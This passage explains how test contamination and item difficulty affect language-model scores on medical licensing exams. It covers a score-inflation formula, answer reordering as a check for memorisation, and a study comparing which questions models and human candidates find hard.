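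If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

c + (1 − c)a.

If a model would get 60% of unseen questions right, memorising a tenth of the test raises its score to 64%. For a model that would get 97% right, the same amount of memorisation adds only 0.3 points, but the leading models in a table may differ by no more than that.

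Changing the order of the answer options is a partial check for memorisation. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that a memorised answer should survive reordering. This holds if the model has memorised the content of the right option. If it has memorised only the letter, its score should fall sharply. A stable score doesn't rule out memorisation, because it can come from either memorised content or knowledge of the subject.

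A model can score highly without having seen leaked questions. The models in the Spanish study came out before the January 2026 examinations, so they can't have trained on them, yet the best model scored 94.8%. Scores can also be unreliable when questions haven't leaked. Lasik and colleagues found little evidence of leaked questions in their Polish examinations, but their changes to the format lowered the best model's score by about 30 points.

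### What is hard for models and what is hard for people

Even if the answer key is correct and no questions have leaked, a model and a human candidate with the same score may have found different questions difficult. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón examined this with 12 configurations: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with a neutral prompt and an expert prompt. The most accurate configuration answered 795 of 839 questions correctly (94.8%).

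For each question, the researchers calculated the share of human candidates and the share of the 12 configurations that answered correctly. They then compared the question rankings from the two shares using Spearman's ρ, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. On the 828 questions with complete data, ρ was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45).

The value could not have been anywhere near 1. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so 80.7% of the questions are tied for easiest. Even if the models had found the remaining questions hard in exactly the human order, the ties would have limited ρ to about

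√(1 − 0.807³) ≈ 0.69.

For a more realistic comparison, the researchers ran a simulation that assumed people and models find the same questions hard, and that models are better by the same amount on every question. It predicted a correlation of 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66. The observed correlation of 0.40 is well below that range, so a general advantage on one shared scale of difficulty doesn't explain the models' results.

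The ties also mean that four-fifths of the questions provide no information about which configuration is better. Their results differ on only 160 questions, which each configuration answered just once.

García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón examined 672 model errors and found no sign that models share human misconceptions. The models picked the wrong option most popular with human candidates about as often as would be expected from the plausibility of the options alone. The difference was −1.25 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4.53 to 2.19.
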